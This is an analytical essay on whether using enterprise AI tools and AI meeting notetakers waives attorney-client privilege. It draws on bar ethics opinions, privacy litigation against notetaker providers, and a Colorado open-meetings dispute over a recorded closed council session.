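Lawyers already give privileged documents to hosting companies, which store email and files as a general service unconnected to any lawsuit. They also give them to litigation-support vendors, which copy, index and search documents for a particular case on the lawyers' instructions, and whose staff may read every page. Opponents rarely claim that either arrangement waives privilege.

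An enterprise AI tool that a lawyer uses to summarise 400 invoices closely resembles a litigation-support vendor. The lawyer chose the tool, needs its output to give advice, and has a contract requiring secrecy, so *Kovel* may also help. An office assistant looks more like a host, because staff use it for everything and no lawyer directs it. The argument that hosting does not waive protection rests on custom and reasonable care, not on any legal need for the host's help.

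*Sanmina*, in which a company lost attorney-client privilege in two memos by giving them to a valuation firm, is the best precedent against the comparison with hosting. A contractor could say that the university likewise gave its memo to Microsoft for something other than legal advice. But people at the valuation firm received the memos and used them for the firm's own professional opinion. When software returns a summary to the person who asked for it, no one at Microsoft has formed an opinion, and no one there may have read the memo. If Microsoft's staff did read the memo and use it for Microsoft's own purposes, the university's case would be much closer to *Sanmina*.

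The comparison with vendors makes a stronger case for protecting what users put into the tool than what it produces, because better contract terms do not answer Judge Rakoff's point that a chatbot is not a lawyer. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that discussions of legal strategy are not automatically privileged, even on a confidential platform inside a company.

A summary of the lawyer's memo avoids this difficulty because it repeats advice that was already privileged. But if the secretary then asks Copilot whether the university should settle, the answer comes from the software rather than the lawyer. To protect that exchange, the university would have to show that she asked in order to consult the lawyer, or that the exchange is work product.

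### The contract terms that matter

McGuireWoods (2026) says in its summary of *Heppner* that a court may find confidentiality has been lost if the provider's terms let it keep inputs, train on them or disclose them.

A promise not to train on customers' inputs is the easiest one to obtain and to explain to a judge. It removes the remote chance that a model will repeat the memo, and the stronger objection that the provider is using the client's advice to improve its own product. The promise should cover the whole service, including feedback buttons and optional features.

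**Retention.** The provider should keep its copies only as long as the service needs them. A short retention period also limits what a court can order the provider to preserve. The customer's own copies are easier to forget. They include Microsoft's hidden folder and OpenAI's enterprise logs, which capture "Work user prompts and agent responses", according to OpenAI documentation quoted by Illingworth. Even if the provider deletes everything, a university might still hold years of searchable summaries. Keeping these copies doesn't waive protection, but in a lawsuit the university must search them and claim protection for whatever is privileged.

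A contract that forbids all access by the provider's staff is ideal but often unrealistic, since someone has to investigate faults and abuse. As with litigation-support vendors, human access is tolerable if the staff are bound to secrecy and look at the material only to provide the service. The university should find out which events allow a person to read a prompt, and whether it can disable any of these triggers. The same duties should bind subcontractors, which matters for Copilot because the company behind a model may not be Microsoft. ITPro has reported, for instance, that Anthropic's Claude Cowork tool was coming to Copilot.

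Judge Rakoff relied partly on Anthropic's right to disclose data to government authorities. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* notes that many AI tools and other software, including enterprise versions, have similar language in their privacy policies. If that language alone destroys confidentiality, a business contract for the enterprise version does not preserve it.

A provider's right to disclose data to authorities probably should not be enough to waive privilege. No company can promise to disobey a valid court order, so a rule against any such disclosure would also rule out email hosts and litigation vendors. For work product, *Deloitte* distinguished a firm promise of confidentiality with an exception for subpoenas from a vaguer promise, and that distinction is sensible for privilege too.

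The university should therefore look for the words "required by law" or something equally narrow, and for a duty to give notice. It should also check which document controls, because a strict negotiated agreement may refer to a looser general privacy policy, and the contractor's lawyer will quote the looser one. Clark Hill suggests that organisations also use any right to have their data deleted, since unused rights do little to reduce the risk.

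### No ruling yet on the ordinary institutional case

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an institution with lawyers waives privilege by putting legal advice into an enterprise AI tool. Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* lists the effect of enterprise contracts that guarantee confidentiality among the questions *Heppner* left open. All four cases in Crowell & Moring's tracker, which runs to the October ruling against Boteach, concern individuals. In May, Charlotin's database contained nine rulings, none on this point.

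The closest cases were decided on other grounds. The Conservation Law Foundation had lawyers and a dedicated Microsoft cloud environment, but its case was about an expert's duty to disclose.

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI lost a privilege claim over a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs in the New York copyright litigation. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, OpenAI said that its employees and counsel had written the prompts after in-house lawyers advised them to work together on copyright compliance. The court found that the spreadsheet was an ordinary business document. It had no privilege heading or comments from in-house counsel, and two entries suggesting that someone contact counsel did not make it legal advice. The case did not raise the question of whether using an outside provider waives privilege.

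The same order dealt with a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up for legal questions at its general counsel's direction. The court refused to protect the channel as a whole and examined each message. An institution that creates a Copilot workspace for legal matters should expect the same treatment, however good its contract is. Favro recommends labelling privileged documents and adding a sentence, when they are written, to explain why they exist. Doing the same for AI summaries would be sensible.

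In the Delaware case *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund v. Lane*, decided on 28 August 2026, AI-generated transcripts of a company's board meetings became trial evidence with no reported dispute over privilege. The board had refused to accept an investor's nominees for director. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) reports that both sides submitted the transcripts as joint exhibits. The official minutes recorded that the board had adopted a defensive measure to protect stockholders. In the AI transcript, the chairman called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position". The court ruled for the investor and cited the transcripts when it assessed the board's motives.

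## New York City Bar Opinion 2025-6: AI notetakers in meetings with lawyers

The AI transcripts in *ATG Capital* became trial evidence because software had recorded the company's board. An AI notetaker records, transcribes and summarises a meeting. If a lawyer is giving advice, it may capture the conversation that privilege exists to protect. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings*, which draws on a June 2026 memo by the law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, courts had not yet directly addressed whether such recording waives privilege. Bar associations have given much more guidance, but their ethics committees interpret lawyers' professional duties and cannot decide what a client must hand over to an opponent.

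### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that most states have adapted for their own lawyers. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. ABA opinions are not binding, as Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes, but many state bars use this one as a baseline.

The opinion first covers competence, which requires lawyers to understand the AI tools they use, and then confidentiality. Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without permission. On confidentiality, the committee was most concerned about "self-learning" tools, which use what people type to improve later answers and so might reveal one client's information to another user. This could happen even if only one firm uses the tool, because the other user might be a colleague whom the firm has kept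 off the case. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a self-learning tool.

To obtain informed consent, the lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what it might expose and how somebody could use that against the client. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers must also read the provider's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who understands them. If the lawyer enters no information about the client, consent is not necessary.

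The committee conceded that as the technology develops, "the risks may change in ways that would alter our conclusion". Some risks have already changed. Business contracts now commonly forbid training on customers' inputs, so the self-learning category covers fewer of the tools that firms buy. The category is also little help in assessing a notetaker whose provider never trains on recordings but keeps them for years.

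State bars disagree about when lawyers should get a client's consent to use AI. Internet For Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) lists a West Virginia opinion of June 2024 that advises lawyers to get written consent before using any AI tool in a case. Florida recommends consent when a lawyer gives confidential data to an outside AI service. Florida's approach makes more sense, because a client gains very little by signing a form before her lawyer asks a chatbot a general question about contract law.

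### An ethics breach is not a waiver

Rule 1.6 covers more than privileged information, so a lawyer can break it without exposing anything privileged. Clients can also lose privilege when their lawyers have done nothing wrong, because the professional rules do not bind clients. In Olson's (2026) *ABA opinion addresses client rules in engagement letters*, the Boston lawyer Richard Rosensweig says, "It is the client's decision if the client wants to waive the privilege."

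Different people also decide the two questions, using different tests. A disciplinary body asks whether the lawyer took reasonable care, and it can punish carelessness that did no harm. A judge in a lawsuit asks whether the client's communication stayed confidential, and usually also whether the client gave up that confidentiality.

A client's informed consent to a self-learning tool resolves the lawyer's ethics problem but can make waiver easier to prove. Waiver normally requires a voluntary act, and a client's informed acceptance of the risk is strong evidence of one. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff counted a privacy policy against the defendant, who had probably never read it. Lawyers should still explain the risks, but they can avoid this conflict by choosing a tool whose terms keep the material secret, so that the client is not agreeing to disclose anything.

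### Consent to recording in New York

Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued by the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee on 22 December 2025, applies these duties to meetings. It covers lawyers who use AI to record, transcribe and summarise conversations with clients, and clients who do the same with their lawyers.

New York law lets people record conversations they take part in, but the committee concluded that a lawyer must tell the client and get consent before an AI tool records their call. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a summary by a company that publishes digests of ethics opinions, explains why the committee treated AI summaries differently from the notes lawyers have always taken without asking. The software first has to make a voice recording and a transcript, which makes the process materially different from taking notes, even if someone deletes the recording afterwards.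 The committee also reasoned that people speak differently when they know that something is capturing every word. It therefore based the duty on the rule against deception and on loyalty to the client.

Much of this reasoning comes from the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2003-02* (2003), which barred lawyers from routinely taping conversations in secret but allowed it when a lawyer reasonably believed that disclosure would impair "a generally accepted societal good". The ABA had softened its position in June 2001. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* describes the general view as more permissive than New York's. Under that view, secret recording is not unethical in itself if it is legal and not deceitful, but it is always unethical where the law requires everyone's consent, since lawyers may not break the law. Duane Morris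 (2026) lists California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania among the states that require everyone's consent. If one participant dials in from Philadelphia, a New York lawyer should assume that Pennsylvania's stricter law applies.

A further City Bar opinion, dated 5 August 2026, covers recordings of people who are not clients. According to Ezel's *New York City Bar Ethics Opinions*, a lawyer must disclose the plan to record and get every participant's permission, and should not record without a good reason. Board meetings often include non-clients, such as an outside accountant or someone from the insurer.

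### Whether to record at all

The committee told lawyers to consider whether a recording serves the client's interests even when they have consent to record, since a transcript can give great weight to a remark that the lawyer had not thought through.

2Civility, the website of an Illinois commission on lawyers' professionalism, warns that lawyers who know software is recording may be less willing to think aloud or admit that a case is weak, and that clients may leave out sensitive details. Privilege exists to encourage frank talk, so an AI notetaker can undo some of its benefit even when using one doesn't waive it.

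The committee noted that a recording can also support an advice-of-counsel defence, in which a client argues that it acted in good faith by following a lawyer's advice. This benefit is limited because a client who raises that defence puts the advice at issue and so gives up privilege in it. If the university has kept only the lawyer's memo and a page of notes, the contractor will get those, but if it has kept a transcript, he can expect to get everything the lawyer said on the subject, including the doubts she voiced before settling on her advice.

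### Checking the transcript

Lawyers must also check an AI transcript or summary for accuracy before anyone preserves it, because people may rely on it "sometimes even years later". The committee worried about invented statements and words credited to the wrong speaker.

Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker is especially damaging to a privilege claim. "We should hold back the March payment" may be legal advice if the lawyer says it, but it is probably a business decision if the finance officer says it first and nobody has asked for advice. A judge who reads the transcript in private years later will have little except the speaker labels to go by.

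The ABA was less demanding about checking. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. That is sensible for contracts, because anyone can go back to the originals. The words spoken at a meeting are lost unless someone keeps the audio, so New York's stricter rule is better for notetakers. California also leans towards checking everything. Its state bar updated its guidance in May 2026 to cover AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and it requires lawyers to review by hand any filing or decision the agents produce.

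The New York rule is difficult to apply in practice if the university already expects the contractor to sue. The university then has a duty to preserve relevant records, so it can't simply correct the transcript and throw away the faulty version.

### The provider's safeguards

The committee told lawyers to find out where the provider stores recordings and for how long, whether an opponent could obtain them, whether the provider trains on them, and whether the user can delete them. An institution should ask much the same questions about a contract for an enterprise AI tool. For meetings, the committee also told lawyers to check whether the video software records by default. If it does, lawyers should know how to switch that off and what to do after an accidental recording, such as deleting it with the client's permission.

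Two Oregon opinions show that it is unclear what lawyers are supervising when they use such a tool. Formal Opinion 2025-205, of February 2025, treats generative AI much like an assistant who is not a lawyer. The later Formal Opinion 2026-208 concerns AI agents that talk to prospective clients. It requires the lawyer to supervise the company that supplies the agent, not the agent itself, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The newer approach suits notetakers better because only the company can make or break a promise of confidentiality. The best defence of *Heppner* treats Anthropic, not Claude, as the third party for the same reason.

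Nicole Black, whose column the North Carolina Bar Association (2026) quotes, doubts that most of Opinion 2025-6 was necessary, since older opinions already cover technology that handles client information. But she thinks the guidance on clients who record their lawyers was needed. Her doubts are largely right about confidentiality and supervision.

### Clients who bring their own notetaker

A lawyer can't control the accuracy, data retention or security of a tool the client has chosen. The committee suggested three precautions but did not regard any of them as a complete solution. The lawyer can ask the client not to record, warn the client about the risks to confidentiality and privilege, and add a term to the retainer agreement saying that a transcript from the client's own tool will not be conclusive against the lawyer unless the client promptly shares it for review.

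The retainer term mainly protects the lawyer. If a client later sues her over bad advice, it stops him from treating an uncorrected transcript as the definitive record, but it has no effect on the provider's copy of the conversation. The warning is more useful to the client, who owns the privilege and may not know it is at risk.

The ABA went a little further on 20 May 2026, when its Formal Opinion 523 allowed engagement agreements in which the client promises not to record conversations with the lawyer. A lawyer may be able to withdraw from the case if the client substantially breaks such a promise. Rosensweig was surprised that the opinion did not deal more directly with clients' use of AI. Another Boston lawyer, Jessica Gray Kelly, would add a warning against any use of AI tools in connection with the case. But Susan Cohen, who has spent 30 years defending lawyers and other professionals,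 says she has never worried about her clients recording her and sees no reason to clutter an engagement letter with problems that do not arise in a lawyer's practice.

The New York State Bar Association also allows an engagement letter to ban recording. Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues (2026), in *Attorney Professionalism Forum*, explain that under its Ethics Opinion 1270 the letter must not mislead the client about when the lawyer may withdraw, and must not serve as irrevocable advance consent to withdrawal. They offer a sample clause that forbids either side to record without consent. They also suggest that lawyer and client could instead choose a suitably private tool together, which is the better option for a client who will use a notetaker whatever the letter says.

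Syracuse and colleagues also make a bolder argument. New York lawyers must take reasonable steps to prevent accidental disclosure by people "participating in the representation of the client". The four lawyers reason that a client surely participates in his own representation, so his lawyer must try to stop him from losing the privilege by accident. But the phrase more naturally describes the lawyer's helpers, and the rule is meant to stop them, not the client, from revealing the client's secrets. The conclusion is still sound on another ground the four lawyers cite, the duty to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions.

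### Is the provider an outsider in the room?

Suppose the university's governing board meets by video with its lawyer to discuss the contractor's claim, and a notetaker joins the call. (Open-meetings law has its own rules for recording a closed session, but the privilege question would be the same for a private company.)

The board is in a much better position than Heppner was, because the trustees are talking to their lawyer to get legal advice, while he was talking only to a chatbot. Only confidentiality is in doubt, and it depends on whether the notetaker's provider counts as an outsider.

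A secretary who takes minutes or a hired stenographer who is bound to secrecy does not destroy privilege, because they are there to serve the client. A provider that transcribes the call, returns the text and does nothing else with it is in the same position. But a provider that keeps the recording to improve its own products is also serving its own interests.

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* depends on much the same distinction, although it concerns wiretapping. It combines class actions filed in 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs allege that Otter, which makes a popular notetaker, recorded and transcribed meetings without everyone's consent and trained its models on them. Otter replied that it was merely providing a service to the account holder or meeting host.

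In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the case is still at the pleading stage, when a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Lee found it plausible that Otter had kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, so the plaintiffs may argue that it was an eavesdropper. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by reporting that she held Otter to be a third-party eavesdropper. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that she dismissed the claim of unauthorised computer access. She also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy.

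California judges have used two tests to decide when a company that records a call for one of the speakers is a third party. Under the "extension" test, the company is like the speaker's own tape recorder unless it uses the recording for itself. Under the stricter "capability" test, the company is a third party if it could use the recording for itself, whether or not it does. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that another judge in the same district chose the capability test in August 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) sees no clear rule yet, as courts have ruled for both plaintiffs and defendants. On the plaintiffs' account, Otter would be a third party under either test.

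These tests would suit privilege cases fairly well. Judge Rakoff's approach in *Heppner* resembles the capability test, because he asked what Anthropic's policy allowed it to do with the chats, not what it had done with them. A court that preferred the extension test would look at how the provider had used the recording, which would help a board whose notetaker only transcribed. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer, who warns that a conversation may lose its privilege "if the data goes anywhere else" without the participants' knowledge. Taken literally, that is too broad, because any video call goes through a third party's servers.

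*Otter* doesn't apply directly to privilege, however, because wiretap law protects people from being overheard without their consent. If the trustees didn't know about the recording, they have a stronger wiretap claim and a stronger argument against waiver, since they did not choose to disclose anything. The federal Wiretap Act also provides that a privileged communication does not lose its privilege by being intercepted. If the trustees all clicked "accept", the wiretap problem mostly disappears, but the contractor can argue that they knowingly let an outsider listen.

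The newest notetakers may record without the other participants noticing. A proposed class action filed in July 2026 alleges that one of them, Granola, captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears on the call. Clifford Chance warns that recorders are now also disguised as tie clips and credit cards. If one trustee secretly ran a notetaker like Granola, the university could again argue that he had no authority to waive its privilege, especially if the board had banned personal notetakers.

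### Is the transcript privileged?

If the conversation was privileged and nobody has waived the privilege, an accurate transcript of it is privileged too. But board meetings are rarely all legal advice. The lawyer may speak for 20 minutes of a two-hour meeting, and a judge would treat the rest as ordinary business. The judge in the New York copyright litigation took a similar approach, going through OpenAI's legal Slack channel message by message. A transcript at least shows where the advice begins and ends.

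Work-product protection is harder to claim if the notetaker runs at every meeting, because the board would have made the transcript with or without a lawsuit. Parts of the transcript that record the lawyer's analysis of the claim may still qualify, as the record of Dow's lawyers' analysis could in *Deloitte*. But the university would have to rely mainly on attorney-client privilege to protect the trustees' own discussion, and disclosure to an outsider is more likely to waive that privilege than work-product protection.

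The summary needs separate attention because a notetaker typically adds a list of action points, which may include something no one at the meeting said. If the lawyer explained why delaying payment would be risky and the software wrote "consider delaying payment", the university would want the error corrected long before any dispute over whether the page was privileged.

The Cahill memo also warns of subject-matter waiver, quoting a broad statement of the rule from a 1981 Ninth Circuit decision, *Weil v. Investment/Indicators*. But the court in *Weil* limited the waiver to the matter the company had disclosed, because the disclosure came early and had not harmed the opponent. A notetaker's provider is not an opponent, so *Weil* gives the university an argument for keeping any waiver narrow.

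### Minutes and verbatim records

A transcript gives an opponent more material to obtain, but it does not change what the law lets them demand. The contractor could always ask for the unprivileged parts of the board's records and question trustees under oath about them. Two hours of talk come to roughly 18,000 words, while the minutes might fill two pages. The transcript also preserves offhand remarks that trustees have forgotten and could not repeat under oath.

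A Teams meeting can also leave behind three kinds of data, according to Microsoft's *Empowering employees after the call*: the recording, the transcript, and whatever Copilot and the recap feature generate. In a lawsuit, the university would have to search all three.

Lawyers quoted in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* therefore prefer traditional minutes. Doug Raymond of Faegre Drinker wants minutes that are accurate but have "the emphasis that the board would like". An opponent would answer that the transcript is valuable because minutes carry the board's emphasis, as *ATG Capital* showed. Keeping minutes is good advice for a board that wants to leave less evidence, and it also protects people from having half-formed thoughts quoted against them.

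Deleting transcripts on a schedule is a compromise. UMass Lowell's *Important Update on AI Tools Usage* (2025) refers to a 60-day retention period for AI-generated content. The university allows such tools only in Teams and Zoom, which it has contracts with, and strongly advises staff against using them in confidential discussions. Scheduled deletion helps only until someone expects a lawsuit, when the duty to preserve evidence begins to apply to any relevant transcript that still exists.

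### A transcript sent to the wrong person

Lindsay Waninger's lawsuit illustrates how a notetaker can disclose a conversation to someone who has left the meeting, regardless of the provider's terms. Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services dismissed Waninger, a scientist, in a remote meeting with three colleagues on 3 February 2025, while a notetaker called Fireflies.ai was running. The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call* reports that, according to her complaint, the service later emailed her a link to a transcript that continued after she left the call. In it, a manager discussed the ideal person for her old job and added, "hopefully a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination under New Jersey law on 12 August 2026.

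So far these are only her allegations. The published accounts don't indicate that a lawyer was advising on the call, so the case is unlikely to test privilege. If one had been, though, the same software would have sent her the advice too.

Suppose the university and the contractor hold settlement talks by video. The contractor and his lawyer leave, and the university's lawyer stays on to tell two officers how much the claim is really worth. That evening the notetaker emails the full transcript to everyone on the invitation, including the contractor. This is worse than pasting a memo into ChatGPT, because the contractor is the adversary. The university could not rely on *Deloitte* and would have to turn to the rules about mistaken disclosure. If it had left automatic sharing on, a judge might well find it careless. If it had switched sharing off and the software sent the transcript anyway,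 its position would be similar to that of the customers affected by the Copilot fault.

In New York, the contractor's lawyer would also have to tell the sender promptly if she received a document that she knew had been sent by mistake. A 2019 City Bar opinion says that the ethics rule does not itself stop her from using the document, and that whether she may use it is a matter for the law of evidence and procedure. The university could avoid all of this by ending the call and starting another without the notetaker before anyone asks its lawyer a question.

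## Sentinel Colorado v. Rodriguez: closed sessions and the records they leave

A private company can switch off an AI notetaker if it does not want a transcript of its board's talks with a lawyer. A city council or public university may have less choice, because some states require public bodies to record closed sessions. Anyone can then request the recording, even without a lawsuit against the body.

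In *The Sentinel Colorado v. Rodriguez*, a newspaper has been trying since 2022 to get the recording of one closed session. An appeals court ordered the recording's release in 2023, and the Colorado Supreme Court reversed in 2025. Nobody used AI to record the session, but the case is a good guide to what would happen to an AI transcript.

### How open-meetings laws work

Every state has had an open-meetings law since about the 1970s, according to *Massachusetts Open Meeting Law Policy Brief* (Woodland, Ramamurthy and Hubbard, 2026). These laws make meetings public by default. In Colorado, this rule applies whenever a quorum of a local body, or three members if that is fewer, meets to consider public business.

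A public body may close part of a meeting only for a purpose that the statute lists. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington State, explains in *Hot Topics and Recent Developments* that the state's list is exhaustive. Colorado's list includes negotiations, personnel matters and getting a lawyer's advice on "specific legal questions", but a lawyer's presence alone is not enough to close a meeting.

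A Colorado council must also announce which provision it is relying on and describe the topic in as much detail as it can without defeating the purpose of meeting in private. Two-thirds of the quorum present must vote to close the session. The members may hear from their lawyer in the closed session, but they must adopt any policy or position, or take any other formal action, in public.

Members can break open-meetings laws by email. Massachusetts forbids a quorum to discuss public business by email or by passing messages along a chain. In Washington, most of a school board broke the law by exchanging emails about their superintendent's performance. An AI notetaker could easily start such an exchange by emailing every member a summary of the closed session. If one replies that the lawyer was too cautious and a majority join in, they are probably holding an illegal meeting. Massachusetts lets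 members receive documents between meetings only if the documents express no member's opinion, and a summary of a discussion consists mostly of opinions.

### Three protections for one session

An open-meetings statute lets a public body exclude the public from a session, and it often limits who may see the record afterwards. A body can lose this protection by breaking the statute's conditions, such as by giving poor notice or straying from the announced topic. The protection can also expire. In Massachusetts, for example, a board may withhold closed-session minutes only while publishing them would defeat the lawful purpose of the session.

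Attorney-client privilege covers the part of the session in which the members and their lawyer discuss legal advice. Disclosing that advice to an outsider can waive the privilege, but a badly worded agenda does not disclose any advice.

The third protection comes from public-records law, which lets people request government documents unless an exemption applies. Exemptions depend mainly on what a document contains. Colorado News Collaborative's *Court of Appeals reverses judge's CORA rulings* notes that Colorado's act requires officials to refuse requests for privileged information, so both privilege and the act can protect legal advice. If the university's board meets privately without a lawyer to discuss the price of a building, it needs some other protection for its notes.

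Different officials may enforce each protection. iBerkshires reports that the Massachusetts attorney general's office found a town board had broken the open-meetings law in how it handled a complaint about closed-session minutes. The office declined to rule on the board's redactions to those minutes because that law gives it no authority to decide questions of privilege or public-records exemptions.

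### What the Aurora council did

In January 2022 Danielle Jurinsky, a member of the city council in Aurora, Colorado, called the police chief and deputy chief "trash" on a radio show and said they should go. Another member began proceedings to censure her. On 14 March the council went into closed session. The agenda described the item as "Legal Advice", cited the statute and estimated that it would take an hour, but did not mention the censure.

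In the session, the council took a roll call and directed its special counsel, a lawyer appointed for the matter, to end the investigation and reach an agreement with Jurinsky. The city recorded all of this. Hoffmann and Vera (2023) explain in *Appellee's Answer Brief*, the city's filing in the appeals court, that Aurora records even privileged discussions, although the statute does not require it.

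A reporter for The Sentinel, the local newspaper, asked for the recording four days later. The city refused, claiming privilege. On 28 March the council approved the agreement in public. The published agenda papers included a letter from the special counsel describing the instructions he had received and the terms of the agreement. Under those terms, the city would pay Jurinsky's lawyers $16,162.50.

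The newspaper sued. According to *The Sentinel Colorado v. Rodriguez*, a case page by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which represented the newspaper, the session "did not, in fact, involve attorney-client communications". Judge Elizabeth Beebe Volz listened to the recording in private and disagreed, finding that the council had met to hear from its lawyer about the censure process. In July she nevertheless ordered the city to release the recording because the notice was inadequate, but let the city argue privilege first. In September she reversed that decision, ruling that the public meeting had cured the inadequate notice.

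### The 2023 ruling

In *The Sentinel Colorado v. Rodriguez* (2023), the Colorado Court of Appeals reversed the trial court. The city conceded that its notice was defective, and the court agreed. The council could have named the subject, since privilege ordinarily protects a lawyer's advice but not its topic.

The court also held that the roll call was an illegal formal action. The city argued that the council had only given its lawyer directions, as any client must, and had voted properly on 28 March. But the lawyer wrote in his letter that he had already terminated the investigation, and that the matter was dismissed with effect from 15 March, 13 days before the public vote. The city's argument would be good if he had only drafted an agreement for the council to consider.

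Colorado courts allow a body to cure an illegal decision by reconsidering it in public, provided the second meeting does not merely approve the earlier decision. The appeals court held that this rule applies only when someone wants a court to overturn the decision. The Sentinel was indifferent to the outcome of the censure and wanted to know what members had said, which a later meeting could not reveal.

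The court held that the council had waived privilege over the session because the letter described "everything that occurred" there. It ordered the city to hand over the recording but denied the newspaper its legal fees, reasoning that a corporation is not a "citizen" under the fees provision.

The waiver ruling was the weakest part of the decision. A client who announces "I have told my lawyer to settle" reveals that instruction, but not everything the lawyer said in the hour before it.

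### What the Colorado Supreme Court changed

In *The Sentinel Colorado v. Rodriguez*, decided on 7 October 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court reversed on both waiver and fees, so the 2023 order to release the recording no longer stands. The court compared the letter with what a lawyer might have said in the session. The letter set out the charges, the procedure, the fact of the meeting and the terms of the agreement. It did not reveal whether the special counsel had recommended an agreement, or what he thought it should contain. The court held that the letter contained facts, and that publishing facts does not waive privilege. It also put the burden of proving waiver on whoever seeks the record.

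The justices left the 2023 rulings on formal action and cure alone and treated the defective notice as conceded. The harder question was whether a defective notice by itself makes the recording public, including the privileged parts. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, citing appeals rulings from 1998, 2004 and 2020, had asked the court to say that it does, but the court declined, as Roberts, the coalition's director, reports in *CO Supreme Court*.

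The newspaper relied on the 2020 ruling *Guy v. Whitsitt*, in which a resident won the right to closed-session records because the town council of Basalt had given poor notice. The Supreme Court said that *Guy* "does not speak to the attorney-client privilege at all", a strong hint that a council that gives poor notice loses its statutory secrecy but not necessarily its privilege. This seems the better rule, because proper notice would have told the public the topic but not the lawyer's advice. Releasing the advice therefore goes further than correcting the mistake.

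About three months later the two sides were back before the trial court. According to Roberts, in *Aurora Sentinel and city of Aurora back in district court*, the newspaper argues that the Supreme Court recognised a duty to disclose the recording, while the city argues that the court affirmed the decision to withhold it. Both overstate the ruling, because the court described a statute that opens the "portion of the record" containing the illegal conduct, which may be only a few minutes, and did not endorse the trial judge's reasons for withholding the rest. A sensible outcome would be to release the roll call, which the special counsel's letter has already described, and withhold his advice.

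The newspaper has another argument that could defeat the privilege entirely. Jurinsky attended the session, and the newspaper says her lawyer did too. She was a council member but also the council's opponent in the matter under discussion. The Supreme Court declined to consider her lawyer's presence because the newspaper had raised it too late and it was outside the question the court had agreed to decide. The city says the issue is also outside the scope of the remand. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

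Judge Volz ordered the release of a different Aurora recording, of a meeting on 13 October 2023. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the city had given no notice of a closed session, and that she concluded the recording was public.

### If Aurora had used a notetaker

An AI summary would have strengthened the newspaper's case, because AI notetakers often end with a list of decisions and action points. Judge Volz heard the recording and thought the council had not voted, while the appeals court concluded from a letter that it had. A page headed "Decisions" with the entry "End the investigation" would have made the city's position much harder to defend, even if the software had chosen the heading without distinguishing a vote from an instruction.

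A leaked summary could also persuade a judge to listen to a closed-session recording. In Colorado, the judge will do so only if the requester shows grounds for a reasonable belief that the public body broke the law. Aurora complained that the newspaper had offered little except its own articles, and a leaked summary would be better evidence than those.

If staff had attached an AI summary to the public agenda in place of the special counsel's letter, the Supreme Court's test would have protected the city's privilege only if the summary had kept to the facts. "Council discussed the censure process with counsel" does not disclose legal advice, but "Counsel warned that the charges were weak" does. A summary is likely to include sentences like the second because they report the interesting part of the meeting, so someone who knows the difference has to read it before it goes into an agenda packet.

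A judge can redact the legal advice in an accurate 20-page transcript much faster than in an hour of audio. Colorado law also opens to the public any "substantial discussion" of matters outside the permitted list, and such discussion is much easier to find in a searchable transcript.

### Which states require a recording

States differ on whether a closed session should leave a record. The table compares the rules in Colorado and Washington with those in the Illinois Open Meetings Act, chapter 551 of the Texas Government Code and California's Brown Act, which covers local bodies.

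| State | Must the body record a closed session? | Who may see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Yes, except for privileged legal advice | A judge, and the public for any part in which the judge finds a violation |
| Illinois | Yes, every closed meeting, in audio or video | Normally nobody outside the body, except a judge in an open-meetings lawsuit |
| Texas | Yes, or keep a certified agenda, except for private consultation with its lawyer | The public only under a court order |
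| California | No, but a clerk may keep a minute book | Members, and a court if someone alleges a violation |
| Washington | No, and it need not keep minutes | Whoever the public-records law allows |

The argument for recording closed sessions is that nobody can otherwise check what happened in them. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the council of Lakewood, another Colorado city, had broken the law in 2024 by announcing that it would receive legal advice about a lawsuit without naming the issue. The city argued that saying more might waive privilege, according to *Judge: Lakewood City Council's announcement of executive session violated open meetings law* (Roberts, 2026). The judge replied that the council could have named a topic, such as enforcement of the zoning ordinance, and still kept the advice secret. The resident who sued won her costs and legal fees, but the judge could not release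 a recording because the council had not made one.

Lakewood ended up better off than Aurora, which recorded more than it had to and has been in court over it ever since. MRSC tells Washington's local governments that minutes of a closed session are neither required nor recommended. The same article says AI notetakers may be useful to staff who have to take minutes while participating in a meeting, provided that someone checks the result. It does not connect the two points, but together they mean that the clerk should switch the notetaker off before a closed session begins.

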